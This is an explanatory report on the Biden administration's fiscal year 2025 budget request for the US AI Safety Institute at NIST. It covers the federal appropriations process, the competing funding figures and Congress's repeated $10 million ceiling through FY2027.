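# The Biden administration's fiscal year 2025 budget request for the US AI Safety Institute

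## The institute and how federal money reaches it

In March 2024, President Joe Biden sent Congress a budget request for fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ran from October 2024 through September 2025. It included new money for the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The institute's job was to test advanced AI models and write guidance on their risks. The widely reported figure of $65 million covered AI work across the whole department, and the institute's share was smaller. Congress did not provide the increase.

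### NIST and the founding of the institute

NIST is the federal government's measurement laboratory. Congress founded it as the National Bureau of Standards, and it took its present name in 1988. Its atomic clock in Boulder, Colorado supplies the official time for stamping financial transactions, and its staff write widely used guides to cybersecurity. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it can publish a standard or a test method but cannot order a company to use one. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress*, the agency released its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling the harms that AI systems can cause, in January 2023.

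*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to complete several tasks through NIST's director. Under Section 4.1, NIST was to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI and start work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to publish guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) and help make testing environments available. The deadline was July 26, 2024, two months before FY2025 began, so the FY2025 request could not have paid for this first round of work. The order itself provided no money. A clause near the end made it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies had to carry it out with whatever Congress gave them.

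Section 4.1 does not mention a safety institute. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Akin Gump, dates the announcement to November 1, two days after the order. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain at the time for an international summit on AI safety. The Department of Commerce (2023) said in its press release that the institute would support the department's duties under the order, above all by evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, offer test environments to researchers, and work with its British counterpart. NIST began looking for outside collaborators on November 2. In February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organizations.

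Official documents were inconsistent about whether the institute already existed. When Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, NIST's bulletin, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, used "will be established" in one sentence and "was established" two sentences later. In March 2024, the White House still wrote in the *Department of Commerce* chapter of the president's budget that NIST "would establish" the institute.

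The Department of Commerce gave duties under the order to the institute, to the Bureau of Industry and Security (which runs export controls), and to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. A figure for the department's AI work therefore covers more than the institute.

### No statute and no budget line

Commerce created the institute by executive action. Congress had passed no law naming it, and NIST's budget had no line for it. The FY2024 request could not have included one because Biden sent it to Congress in March 2023, about eight months before the institute was announced.

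An authorization is a law that sets up an agency or program and may state how much Congress could spend on it. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit the money. Saturno and Lynch (2022) explain in *The Appropriations Process*, a guide from Congress's research service, that an authorization provides no funds by itself and that Congress need not fund everything it authorizes. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set growth targets for NIST and two other science agencies, but Ambrose (2024), in *Science Agencies Squeezed Under Budget Caps for FY24 and FY25*, put the three of them about $8 billion below those targets in FY2024. A president's budget request is a recommendation and has less force than either kind of law.

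Opponents emphasized that no statute authorized the institute. National Review's October 2024 opinion piece *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* argued that the institute had no authorization "to receive funding or even exist" and that Congress had never appropriated anything for it. The second claim is overstated, since seven months earlier Congress had let NIST spend up to $10 million of its research money on the institute. The title also wrongly calls the institute regulatory, though the White House had invited that description by promising technical guidance for regulators to use in rulemaking and enforcement.

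The charge of illegality looks weak as well. Congress gives NIST's laboratories most of their money as a lump sum. Under GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the legal manual of Congress's audit office, an agency may divide a lump sum among the permitted purposes as it sees fit. In the leading case, *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), a unanimous Supreme Court held that judges could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to close a program for children in the Southwest and move the money to a nationwide one. Saturno and Lynch write that the principle that authorization should come before appropriation comes from the internal rules of the House and Senate. Congress can still fund an unauthorized program.

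But NIST's freedom to fund the institute from a lump sum, without a specific instruction from Congress, also meant it could stop doing so. In GAO's view, an agency can generally give a program nothing, as long as no law makes the program mandatory and the money goes to other authorized uses. Supporters therefore wanted a statute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and several colleagues tried in 2024 to establish and fund the institute through an appropriations bill, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI*, which urges Congress to authorize the institute permanently. Obernolte was still preparing such a bill after the institute was renamed in 2025, MeriTalk reported.

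### From proposal to spending

A new program begins as a proposal inside the agency. NIST separates its base, the money an activity already receives, from program increases, the additional money it requests. For example, its FY2025 plan for quantum technology has a base of $54.0 million and an increase of $13.9 million, for a total of $67.9 million. NIST built its AI request in the same way. Congress can refuse an increase without changing the base, so the increase is easier to lose. Cuts can come early, because the Commerce Department checks NIST's proposal against the secretary's priorities before sending it on (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*).

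The proposal then goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget. According to *The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2024), OMB's examiners question the agency, senior officials settle on a figure, and OMB sends its decision back in a step called "passback". The figure may be lower than the agency's request, and the agency can appeal, sometimes as far as the president. Agencies usually submit their proposals in September, 13 months before the fiscal year starts. On that schedule, Commerce's FY2025 proposal would have reached OMB before Biden signed the executive order, so the institute's money probably entered the request late, during OMB's review.

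The law requires the president to send the budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, but sets no penalty for lateness. Agencies add detailed justification books, and their officials testify at hearings. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then take up the proposal. Each committee has 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one annual bill. The bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies funds NIST, along with the Census Bureau, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the FBI. The full committee normally sets a ceiling for each subcommittee. Once a bill reaches its ceiling, any extra money for AI testing has to come from something else in the same bill.

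The committees also write reports on how they expect agencies to use the money. These reports are not legally binding, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committees will decide their funding the next year. The two chambers must then pass identical text, and in the Senate it can take 60 votes to end debate. A proposal may do well in one chamber's bill and still be dropped in the final negotiations. The final law comes with an explanatory statement, negotiated by the two committees, that works much like the earlier reports.

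Congress can fund a new activity by raising an account's total, which provides new money, or by letting the agency spend "up to" a certain sum from an account whose total stays the same or shrinks. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, and every dollar the agency spends this way comes out of other work. The institute's first money came from an existing account in this way. In slides on the FY2024 law, NIST (2024) wrote that it would "reprogram" up to $10 million for the institute out of $857 million in research funds. Reprogramming means moving money between activities within one account. The $857 million was a cut from $890 million the year before.

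After an appropriations bill is signed into law, OMB must apportion the money before NIST receives it. This means releasing it in portions, usually by quarter or by project. According to Szakal's chart, NIST also drafts a spending plan, which Commerce and OMB review and Congress approves before the funds arrive. This can take a good part of the year. Slides from NIST (2026) listed its FY2026 spending plan as still under review in the executive branch, although the appropriations had already become law.

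The most common delay comes earlier, when Congress misses the October 1 start of the fiscal year. Since FY1977 it has finished all its regular appropriations bills on time in only four years, most recently for FY1997. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, generally at the previous year's rate. Saturno and Lynch note that most of these laws forbid agencies to start new programs. Congress can write in exceptions, known as anomalies, but someone has to persuade it to. A continuing resolution does little harm to an old program with a large base, but it holds a new one to whatever it had the year before, which may be nothing. Sometimes Congress extends the stopgap to cover the whole year. NIST was already operating under a continuing resolution when Commerce announced the institute, one month into FY2024, and had to begin the work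 with money it already had.

### The spending caps and the calendar of March 2024

The FY2025 request was also made under spending caps. In spring 2023 the Republican-controlled House agreed to raise the limit on federal borrowing in exchange for caps on discretionary spending, which Congress sets through annual appropriations. The deal consisted of the Fiscal Responsibility Act and a verbal side agreement. According to Ambrose, it held total non-defense spending roughly flat in FY2024 and allowed only 1% growth in FY2025.

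The caps applied to total spending, not to each agency, so Congress could still have favored NIST at another agency's expense. NIST calculated that rising pay and prices alone would add $26.0 million to the cost of existing work in its research account, which funds its laboratories and its AI program. That was 2.7% of the $953.0 million NIST used as its FY2024 baseline. If the account had grown by only 1%, in line with the cap, NIST would have had to cut some existing work before it could pay for anything new.

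The baseline was out of date by the time Congress saw it. Biden signed the FY2024 appropriations for NIST on March 9, 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year, and released the FY2025 request on March 11, five weeks after the legal deadline. NIST had prepared its budget book without a final FY2024 figure, so it used the "FY 2024 Annualized CR", which is the continuing resolution's rate stretched over a full year. For the research account, this was the same as the regular FY2023 amount. The White House also used 2023 for its own comparisons.

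A later NIST budget summary gives the enacted FY2024 amounts, which differ considerably from the earlier figures. Much of the difference comes from earmarks, which are sums that Congress directs to named projects, often outside NIST.

| Millions of dollars | FY2024 stopgap baseline | FY2024 as enacted | FY2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research account, total | 953.0 | 1,080.0 | 975.0 |
| Earmarks within it | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0 |
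| NIST's own research | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
| NIST as a whole | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 |

The budget book shows a decrease of $128.8 million for NIST as a whole, but the request was $38.5 million more than the amount in the law Biden had signed two days before. For NIST's own research, which included the institute, the requested increase was $84.5 million in the budget book and $117.8 million when measured against that law. The research request was nearly 14% more than Congress had just provided, in a year when the cap allowed total non-defense spending to grow by 1%.

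## What the request asked for

NIST's research request included $61.6 million in program increases, of which $47.7 million was for AI and the rest was for quantum technology. The administration also published two larger figures for AI at the Commerce Department, $65 million and $50 million, and all three AI figures overlap.

### The three figures

In the president's budget, the White House listed $65 million department-wide to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", and news reports such as FedScoop's *From research to talent* repeated that figure. This was a small part of the roughly $3 billion Biden requested for AI across the government. The budget's description of the $65 million was almost entirely about the institute, so a reader could easily mistake the whole sum for the institute's.

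The $50 million figure comes from the press release that accompanied the request, *President Biden's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Would Strengthen Commerce Department's Mission*, in which the Department of Commerce assigned all of it to the institute. Two months later, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, used the same figure for the executive order and the institute together in her written testimony to the House Science Committee, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024).

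NIST's budget book lists a $47.7 million increase for the institute and NIST's wider AI research, standards and testing. The book does not divide the sum between them.

Representative Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Science Committee, later asked about the institute's "$50 million price tag". In its written answers to the committee, NIST (2024) allocated $40.1 million to the institute and $9.9 million to AI work in its laboratories. The best available figure for the institute alone is therefore $40.1 million, about $10 million less than in the press release. In the same answer, NIST described the $50 million as "an increase of $41.7 million", which is $6 million less than the increase in the budget book. This may be a misprint for $47.7 million. If so, the $50 million was probably the increase plus $2.3 million that NIST already had, but NIST did not explain the difference.

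The Department of Commerce's *Budget in Brief Fiscal Year 2025* lists the other parts of the $65 million. The largest was $8.9 million and 10 positions for the Bureau of Industry and Security. About $5.6 million of this was for requiring companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and computing power. The other $3.3 million was for rules that would require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who might be able to develop dangerous AI models. The word "regulate," which appears in the president's budget but not in the department's press release, fits the bureau's work much better than the institute's because companies would have had to comply with these requirements.

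The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on information policy, would have received $3 million and four positions for a policy lab on AI and other emerging technologies. Another $1 million would have paid for a chief AI officer and supporting staff at the department.

These parts add up to $62.9 million using the $50 million figure for NIST, or $60.6 million using the $47.7 million figure. Both totals fall short of $65 million, and the department did not itemize the full amount. Its budget also included a $1.4 million contribution to the US Digital Service, a White House team that helps agencies with technology and hiring. Adding that to the higher total gives $64.3 million, but the department did not label the contribution as AI spending.

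*FY 25 Budget Requests Released*, a report in the trade newsletter WTTL, gave another figure, $76 million. That figure probably double-counts the shares of the export-control bureau and the telecommunications agency, which the $65 million already included.

### Inside the $47.7 million

The increase would have taken NIST's AI program from a base of $35.0 million and 28 positions to $82.7 million and 72 positions. The base funded the agency's AI work in general, and little of it went to the institute. In May 2024 Locascio said NIST was spending $6 million on the institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). The proposed $40.1 million would have been nearly seven times as much.

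NIST proposed to fund this largely by cutting earmarks. In the research account, it would drop $62.5 million in earmarks and add $61.6 million in program increases. This made the request look affordable under the spending caps, but it depended on members of Congress giving up money for their own projects in favor of AI and quantum research.

NIST broke the AI increase down by type of expense:

| Use | Millions of dollars | Share of the increase |
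|---|---|---|
| Grants | 14.0 | 29% |
| Research and development contracts | 13.45 | 28% |
| Pay and benefits | 5.7 | 12% |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 5.1 | 11% |
| Other services from outside the government | 3.8 | 8% |
| Equipment | 2.8 | 6% |
| Everything else, including travel and supplies | 2.9 | 6% |
| Total | 47.7 | 100% |

NIST planned to spend more than half of the increase, $27.45 million, on grants and research contracts for work by other organizations, and less than an eighth on its own new employees. The $5.1 million for communications and utilities is large for an office of this size. It may cover electricity and network capacity for computing, but the budget book does not give a reason.

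The book lists 44 new positions but only 33 full-time equivalents, each of which is one person's work for a full year. Because hiring takes time, NIST assumed that the new jobs would be vacant for a quarter of the first year on average. It therefore reduced the salary total by a quarter, from $5.64 million to $4.23 million. A 2% pay raise brought salaries to $4.32 million, and benefits added $1.38 million, for a total of about $5.7 million. If every job were filled for the whole of the following year, salaries would have cost about $1.4 million more.

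This hiring schedule was optimistic because it implied that new employees would start, on average, around January 1, 2025, three months into the fiscal year, when a stopgap funding law could easily still be delaying new programs.

The plan included positions for 14 computer scientists, 12 information technology specialists, 10 social scientists, four program managers and four support staff. Salaries ranged from about $75,000 to $164,000. The relatively high number of social scientists probably reflects NIST's intention to evaluate AI systems for bias, which is partly a social question.

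### The planned work and its one performance measure

NIST described the institute as a body that would do research jointly with industry, universities and civil society. It would write guidelines and build tools for finding and reducing dangerous capabilities in AI models, and run evaluations itself. It would hold competitions and joint projects on red-teaming and on watermarking (embedding a signal in AI-generated content so that others can identify it). NIST would also study how to make evaluations more reliable, begin building testbeds (controlled setups for running tests), write guidance on transparency, and help organizations use its AI Risk Management Framework.

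In its answers to Lucas, NIST said the institute would pilot tests of the most advanced models before their release and use the new money to turn that pilot into "a reliable apparatus". NIST planned to develop test methods for cyber operations, models' use of software tools, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological risks, among other areas.

The budget book has a single performance measure for all of this: the number of benchmarks that NIST would evaluate using newly developed testbeds. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems. With the increase, NIST expected to evaluate three benchmarks in 2025, five in 2026, seven in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 12 in 2029. Without it, NIST expected to evaluate none in any of those years.

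Congress would have learned very little from these numbers. The zeros were almost automatic, because NIST could hardly evaluate anything on new testbeds without the money to build them. NIST could still have done AI evaluation work, since the $35 million base would have continued. The book also leaves unclear what evaluating a benchmark involves. It could mean checking whether a test measures what its designers intended, or simply running models through it. It is also unclear whether the figures are yearly counts, for a total of 37 by 2029, or a running total that ends at 12.

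The larger problem is that the measure doesn't cover most of what NIST wanted to do. Congress could not have used it to find out how many models the institute had tested before release, whether the tests had uncovered serious risks, or whether companies followed the guidance. Much of the $47.7 million was for work other than the three benchmarks, so dividing the total by three, which gives nearly $16 million each, overstates their cost. NIST could have avoided this problem by adding a count of models tested or guidelines published. The measure does at least commit NIST to numbers that Congress could check later, and the low starting figure is realistic for a program that would still have been hiring.

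### Reactions outside Congress

Some AI safety groups thought the request was too small. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, released its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) the day after the budget. In it, executive director Jason Green-Lowe welcomed the $50 million for the institute but argued that the department's $65 million "pales in comparison" to the billions of dollars going into AI development. Testing a model can cost far less than building one, so that comparison doesn't show how much the government needed to spend, and Green-Lowe did not propose a figure.

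Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, in *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noted that the British AI Safety Institute had started with £100 million (about $126 million). This was more than ten times what its American counterpart had at the time. Even $50 million would have been only about 40% of the British sum, although a starting fund and a one-year request are not quite comparable. Kraprayoon and colleagues also noted that the British institute had already hired several leading AI researchers, and argued that the United States would need much more money to do the same. More money might not have been enough, since the highest salary in NIST's plan was $163,796.

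The broadest support came in a letter to congressional leaders on April 23, 2024. More than 80 organizations signed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which organized it with four other groups. They asked Congress to provide the full $48 million (the $47.7 million rounded up) and objected to recent cuts to NIST. The signers included organizations that disagree about much of AI policy, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the extreme risks of AI. By January 2025 the number of supporters had passed 90, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, another of the letter's organizers.

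Such a wide coalition shows that few companies or advocacy groups had reason to oppose the request. It is weaker evidence that the money was a high priority for any of them, because signing a letter takes little effort and some signers stood to benefit. Universities could compete for NIST's grants, and AI companies generally find voluntary standards easier to accept than binding rules. The letter did go to the right people, the leaders of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees and of the subcommittees that write the bill that funds NIST.

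### The May 2024 hearing

Locascio defended the request before the House Science Committee on May 22. The committee oversees NIST and writes its authorizing laws but does not appropriate money, so a successful hearing could help only indirectly.

In her written testimony, Locascio argued mainly from economic competition. She wrote that people will not adopt technologies they do not trust, and that a country that is slow to adopt them loses its lead. She argued that NIST's measurements and standards would build that trust. She asked Congress to fund the whole request, which included a large sum for repairs to NIST's buildings as well as money for AI.

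At the hearing, Locascio told Lucas that NIST was on target to meet every deadline in the executive order, FedScoop reported. When two Democrats, Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon and Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, asked how low funding might limit the institute, she replied that it would be "very, very tough" to continue writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research without more money. Both statements can be true, because the order's first deadlines were for documents and plans, whereas regular testing needs permanent staff and equipment. But a member looking for savings could have concluded from her answer to Lucas that NIST was managing on $6 million.

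Lucas praised NIST's AI work but called NIST a small agency with thin resources and feared that its added duties would take "focus away from core NIST programs" (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). His concern was reasonable because, after the FY2024 cuts, NIST had frozen hiring and reduced its numbers of students and postdoctoral researchers. It had also scaled back other cybersecurity work to put up to $8.5 million a year into clearing a backlog in the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalog of known software flaws. Lucas's concern could support the request, since new money would have let the institute grow without taking funds from the laboratories, but a member who put core programs first could also have decided that NIST should do less on AI.

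Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, was concerned about "ambiguities in the scope and direction" of the institute's work, and about whether it would concentrate on threats to human existence at the expense of harms that AI was already causing. The request was open to this criticism because the administration had asked Congress for the money ten weeks before the institute published its statement of mission and goals on May 21, the day before the hearing. Locascio answered that the institute would focus on "safety science" and on testing large language models, and promised that all of its work would be based on science. She did not say how the institute would divide its effort between the two kinds of harm.

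## What Congress provided

Congress added no money for the institute in FY2024, FY2025 or FY2026. Each year it let NIST spend up to $10 million of the agency's research funds on the institute.

### FY2024: "up to $10 million"

In January 2024, when the FY2024 appropriations bills were three months late, four senators wrote to the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee to ask for $10 million to set up the institute. They were Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and Democrats Maria Cantwell of Washington and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, they expected NIST to use the money to hire staff, speed up its work on testing environments, pay for joint research and coordinate with companies.

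The final agreement in March included "up to $10 million for establishment of" the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, which described the money as a "down payment". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" without saying that this was a maximum. According to a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), the limit comes from the explanatory statement that accompanied the law.

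The senators had wanted the $10 million on top of NIST's existing budget. A Democratic staff member on the House Science Committee said Congress had not done this and that other research could lose money as a result, according to FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*. NIST's figures support this. The institute's money came out of a research budget that Congress had just cut by $33.3 million, as Szakal's June 2024 slides show. If NIST spent the full $10 million on the institute, its other research would have $847.2 million, $43.3 million (about 5%) less than the year before.

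To comply with the law and its explanatory statement, NIST planned to keep 16 activities at their FY2023 funding levels, so the cuts had to come from its other work. The protected activities included quantum science, cybersecurity, forensic science and research on pyrrhotite, a mineral that can make concrete foundations crumble.

A Senate Republican aide told FedScoop that the research account had received a large increase in FY2023 and would still have more than in FY2022. That is a reasonable defense of the laboratories' overall budget, but the institute had not existed in either year, so NIST had to add a program while its budget shrank.

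Congress more than tripled the earmarks in the research account, and the $160.3 million increase was 16 times the institute's ceiling. Earmarks across all of NIST totaled $303 million, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks*, and senators accounted for $218 million of that. The money was for outside projects such as university research centers and biopharmaceutical equipment. Congress has put many of its science earmarks in NIST's budget since it revived earmarking in 2021, according to *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget* (Ambrose, 2024). NIST's earmarks were higher in FY2023, at about $395 million, but most of that was for construction.

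### FY2025: two committee bills and a stopgap

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees approved FY2025 bills in July 2024. The House Appropriations Committee (2024) recommended $1.415 billion for NIST, $83.5 million less than Biden requested. In its report, the committee supported AI research "within NIST's core mission objectives" and encouraged the agency to continue its evaluation and red-teaming work on biosecurity and cybersecurity. The report's paragraph on AI research does not mention the institute.

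The committee also included "up to the request" for research on critical and emerging technologies, a category that normally covers AI. This wording might have allowed NIST to fund the institute in full, but it set no minimum. The committee recommended $1.003 billion for the research account, $28 million more than the request. That total probably included earmarks, as the FY2024 figure in the same comparison did, so NIST's laboratories could still have received less than Biden requested.

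The Senate committee approved its bill by 26 votes to 3. The bill included $1.535 billion for NIST, $120 million more than the House version, and MeriTalk reported that it fully funded the request for the institute.

Neither bill became law. The Senate bill went onto the Senate calendar on July 25, 2024, and LegiList's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024) lists no later action. Congress instead relied on stopgap laws, the last of which took effect on March 15, 2025, and covered the rest of the fiscal year. That law continued the FY2024 arrangement, including the $10 million ceiling, as Public Knowledge's letter explains. Funding for NIST's own research stayed at $857.2 million, Congress dropped the earmarks, and NIST received none of the $47.7 million increase. Congress also left out other increases at NIST, including the one for quantum technology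 and $178.3 million to modernize a radiation physics building.

In June 2025, Szakal reported that NIST planned to spend $10 million of its existing research money on AI that year. The plan covered test methods, guidance and standards but did not name the institute, so it is unclear whether the institute was to receive the full $10 million.

In May 2025, 24 organizations, including Anthropic, asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee for the $47.7 million in the original request. More than 80 had signed the April 2024 letter, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, which did not join the 2025 request.

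### The size of the gap

The Commerce Department had announced $50 million for the institute and Congress allowed up to $10 million, a shortfall of $40 million. Measured against NIST's request instead, the shortfall is $47.7 million, because NIST asked for that amount in new money and received none.

The results differ because the $10 million came out of NIST's existing funding. The institute could use it to hire people, but the laboratories had $10 million less to spend.

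The $40 million figure is also flawed because part of the $50 million request was for NIST's laboratories, whereas the ceiling applied only to the institute. The institute's share of the request was $40.1 million, so its gap was at least $30.1 million. The gap was larger if NIST spent less than the ceiling, as it was doing in May 2024. The best estimates are a gap of $30 million or more for the institute and $47.7 million for NIST as a whole.

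NIST might not have been able to spend the full increase during FY2025. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency had $51.0 million for AI in FY2025 but committed only $38.2 million of it to salaries, contracts and other costs that year. It planned to commit $14.0 million more than its new appropriation in FY2026, which suggests it carried the unused money forward. Congress had passed the full-year funding law almost halfway through FY2025, and NIST then needed approval for its spending plan. If NIST had received another $47.7 million, much of the extra work would probably have slipped into FY2026.

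### Why the increase failed

The spending caps made any increase difficult. Matt Hourihan of the Federation of American Scientists told FedScoop that the caps had limited even Biden's request. In FY2024, Ambrose wrote, science programs "often lost out to other priorities in a mostly zero-sum budget". But the Senate committee included money for the institute while the caps were in force. The $47.7 million was less than 0.1% of its $73.7 billion bill, so Congress could have afforded the increase if both chambers had made it a priority.

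Earmarks are only a partly convincing explanation. They competed with NIST's own work for space in the FY2024 bill, and Axios reported concern that they would hurt the agency's operations. The administration had proposed cutting earmarks to pay for AI and quantum research. But when Congress dropped $222.8 million in research earmarks in FY2025, NIST's laboratories received none of the savings. This is only weak evidence of how Congress would have divided the money in a regular bill, because FY2025 was funded by a full-year stopgap, which mostly repeats the previous year's amounts.

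The change of administration also hurt the request. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, and by March the White House had little reason to ask for an exception for Biden's AI program. But Congress had refused to add money in FY2024, when Democrats held the White House and the Senate, and it had missed the October 2024 deadline for the FY2025 bills before Trump won the election.

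Doubts about the institute may have influenced the House. The committee's phrase about NIST's "core mission" resembles Lucas's worry that AI would distract the agency from its core programs. But the institute had Republican supporters in both chambers, and the House committee's wording would have allowed NIST to spend more on AI. These doubts probably do more to explain why the House made no firm commitment than why the institute received no new money.

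The most direct reason the institute did not receive the increase was that Congress never passed a regular FY2025 appropriations bill. If it had, negotiators would have had to reconcile the Senate's full funding with the House's vaguer language, and the institute would probably have received at least part of the increase.

### FY2026 and FY2027

Congress did pass a regular appropriations bill for FY2026, after the caps had expired, but it kept the same ceiling for the institute, by then renamed CAISI. The explanatory statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to $10,000,000", with no minimum, to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

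This time, the Trump White House proposed cutting NIST's research by $150 million, and its May 2025 budget outline did not mention NIST's AI work. Congress rejected most of the cut. According to Szakal's March 2026 slides, funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.3 million to $843.9 million, while earmarks returned to the research account at $405.3 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee advertised $1.25 billion for advances in AI, quantum science and other fields in a bill summary, but almost a third of that was earmarks.

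In April 2026 the Trump administration requested $27 million for CAISI in FY2027, an increase of $16.1 million over a base of $11 million. The base was probably the $10 million ceiling plus about $0.9 million for inflation. If so, NIST had come to treat the ceiling as CAISI's normal budget. The CAISI increase was the only program increase in the NIST request, which would have cut the agency's own research by $114.7 million.

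About $11 million of the increase was for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million was for research and published evaluations. NIST wanted 34 new positions. Compared with Biden's request, a larger share of the increase would have gone to pay and benefits (about a third, rather than an eighth) and a much smaller share to outside grants and research contracts. NIST also chose a more useful performance measure, the number of evaluation reports it would publish on advanced models. It expected to publish eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

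The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 in May 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill included $725 million for NIST research, excluding earmarks, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. That was $119 million less than in FY2026 and slightly less than Trump had requested, so any growth at CAISI would have meant deeper cuts elsewhere in NIST.

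The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began. In the introduction to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee expressed general support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies.

In early December 2026, the government was running on another continuing resolution, due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. CAISI was therefore probably in its fourth fiscal year under the $10 million ceiling.

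### Attempts to authorize the institute

Supporters also tried to establish the institute in law. Senators considered the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, which included a section on the institute, but it did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Obernolte's attempt to establish the institute through an appropriations bill also failed.

Obernolte made more progress in 2026, when the House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25 for his bill to establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the existing ceiling but $7 million less than the Trump administration requested for FY2027.

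Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed but that this would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chair, Brian Babin of Texas, also supported a higher amount but did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill.

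Even at $100 million, CAISI would have needed an appropriation. Another 2026 House bill, H.R. 8516, would establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to its text on Bill Sponsor. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would establish CAISI in law and override many state AI laws. Including both provisions could make the draft harder to pass, because members who support CAISI may oppose overriding state laws.

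CAISI still had no authorizing statute when the committee voted in June. The table compares what presidents requested with what Congress enacted, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Requested for the institute or CAISI | Allowed for the institute or CAISI | Requested for NIST | Enacted for NIST | Earmarks in the enacted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None; the request predated the institute | Up to 10 | About 1,630 | 1,460.0 | 303.0 |
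| 2025 | 40.1 | Up to 10 | 1,498.5 | 1,156.9 | 0 |
| 2026 | No figure in the May 2025 outline | Up to 10 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 663.2 |
| 2027 | 27.0 | Stopgap until December 11, 2026 | 853.9 | No full-year law yet | No full-year law yet |

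## What the shortfall did to the institute's work and credibility

Even without the increase, the institute recruited senior staff, reached testing agreements with two leading AI companies and tested some of their models before release. The lack of money limited how much of this it could do. Its leadership, name and mission later changed mainly because a new administration took office.

### Results on a small budget

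In early 2024 the institute had its first leaders but no clear source of money, as VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported. In April it added five people to its executive team, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Kelly's June slides, published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), described a team recruited from AI companies, universities and government, with offices in San Francisco and Washington.

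Locascio told the House Science Committee in May that budget cuts had forced NIST to pause new work on standards for electric vehicles and on clinical and biological standards, FedScoop reported. The institute did not cause those cuts, but it drew on the same reduced research budget.

On August 29, 2024, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research, testing and evaluation. The two companies agreed to cooperate even though the institute had been spending only $6 million three months earlier. The institute and its British counterpart then published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The US institute also issued draft guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models, and hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

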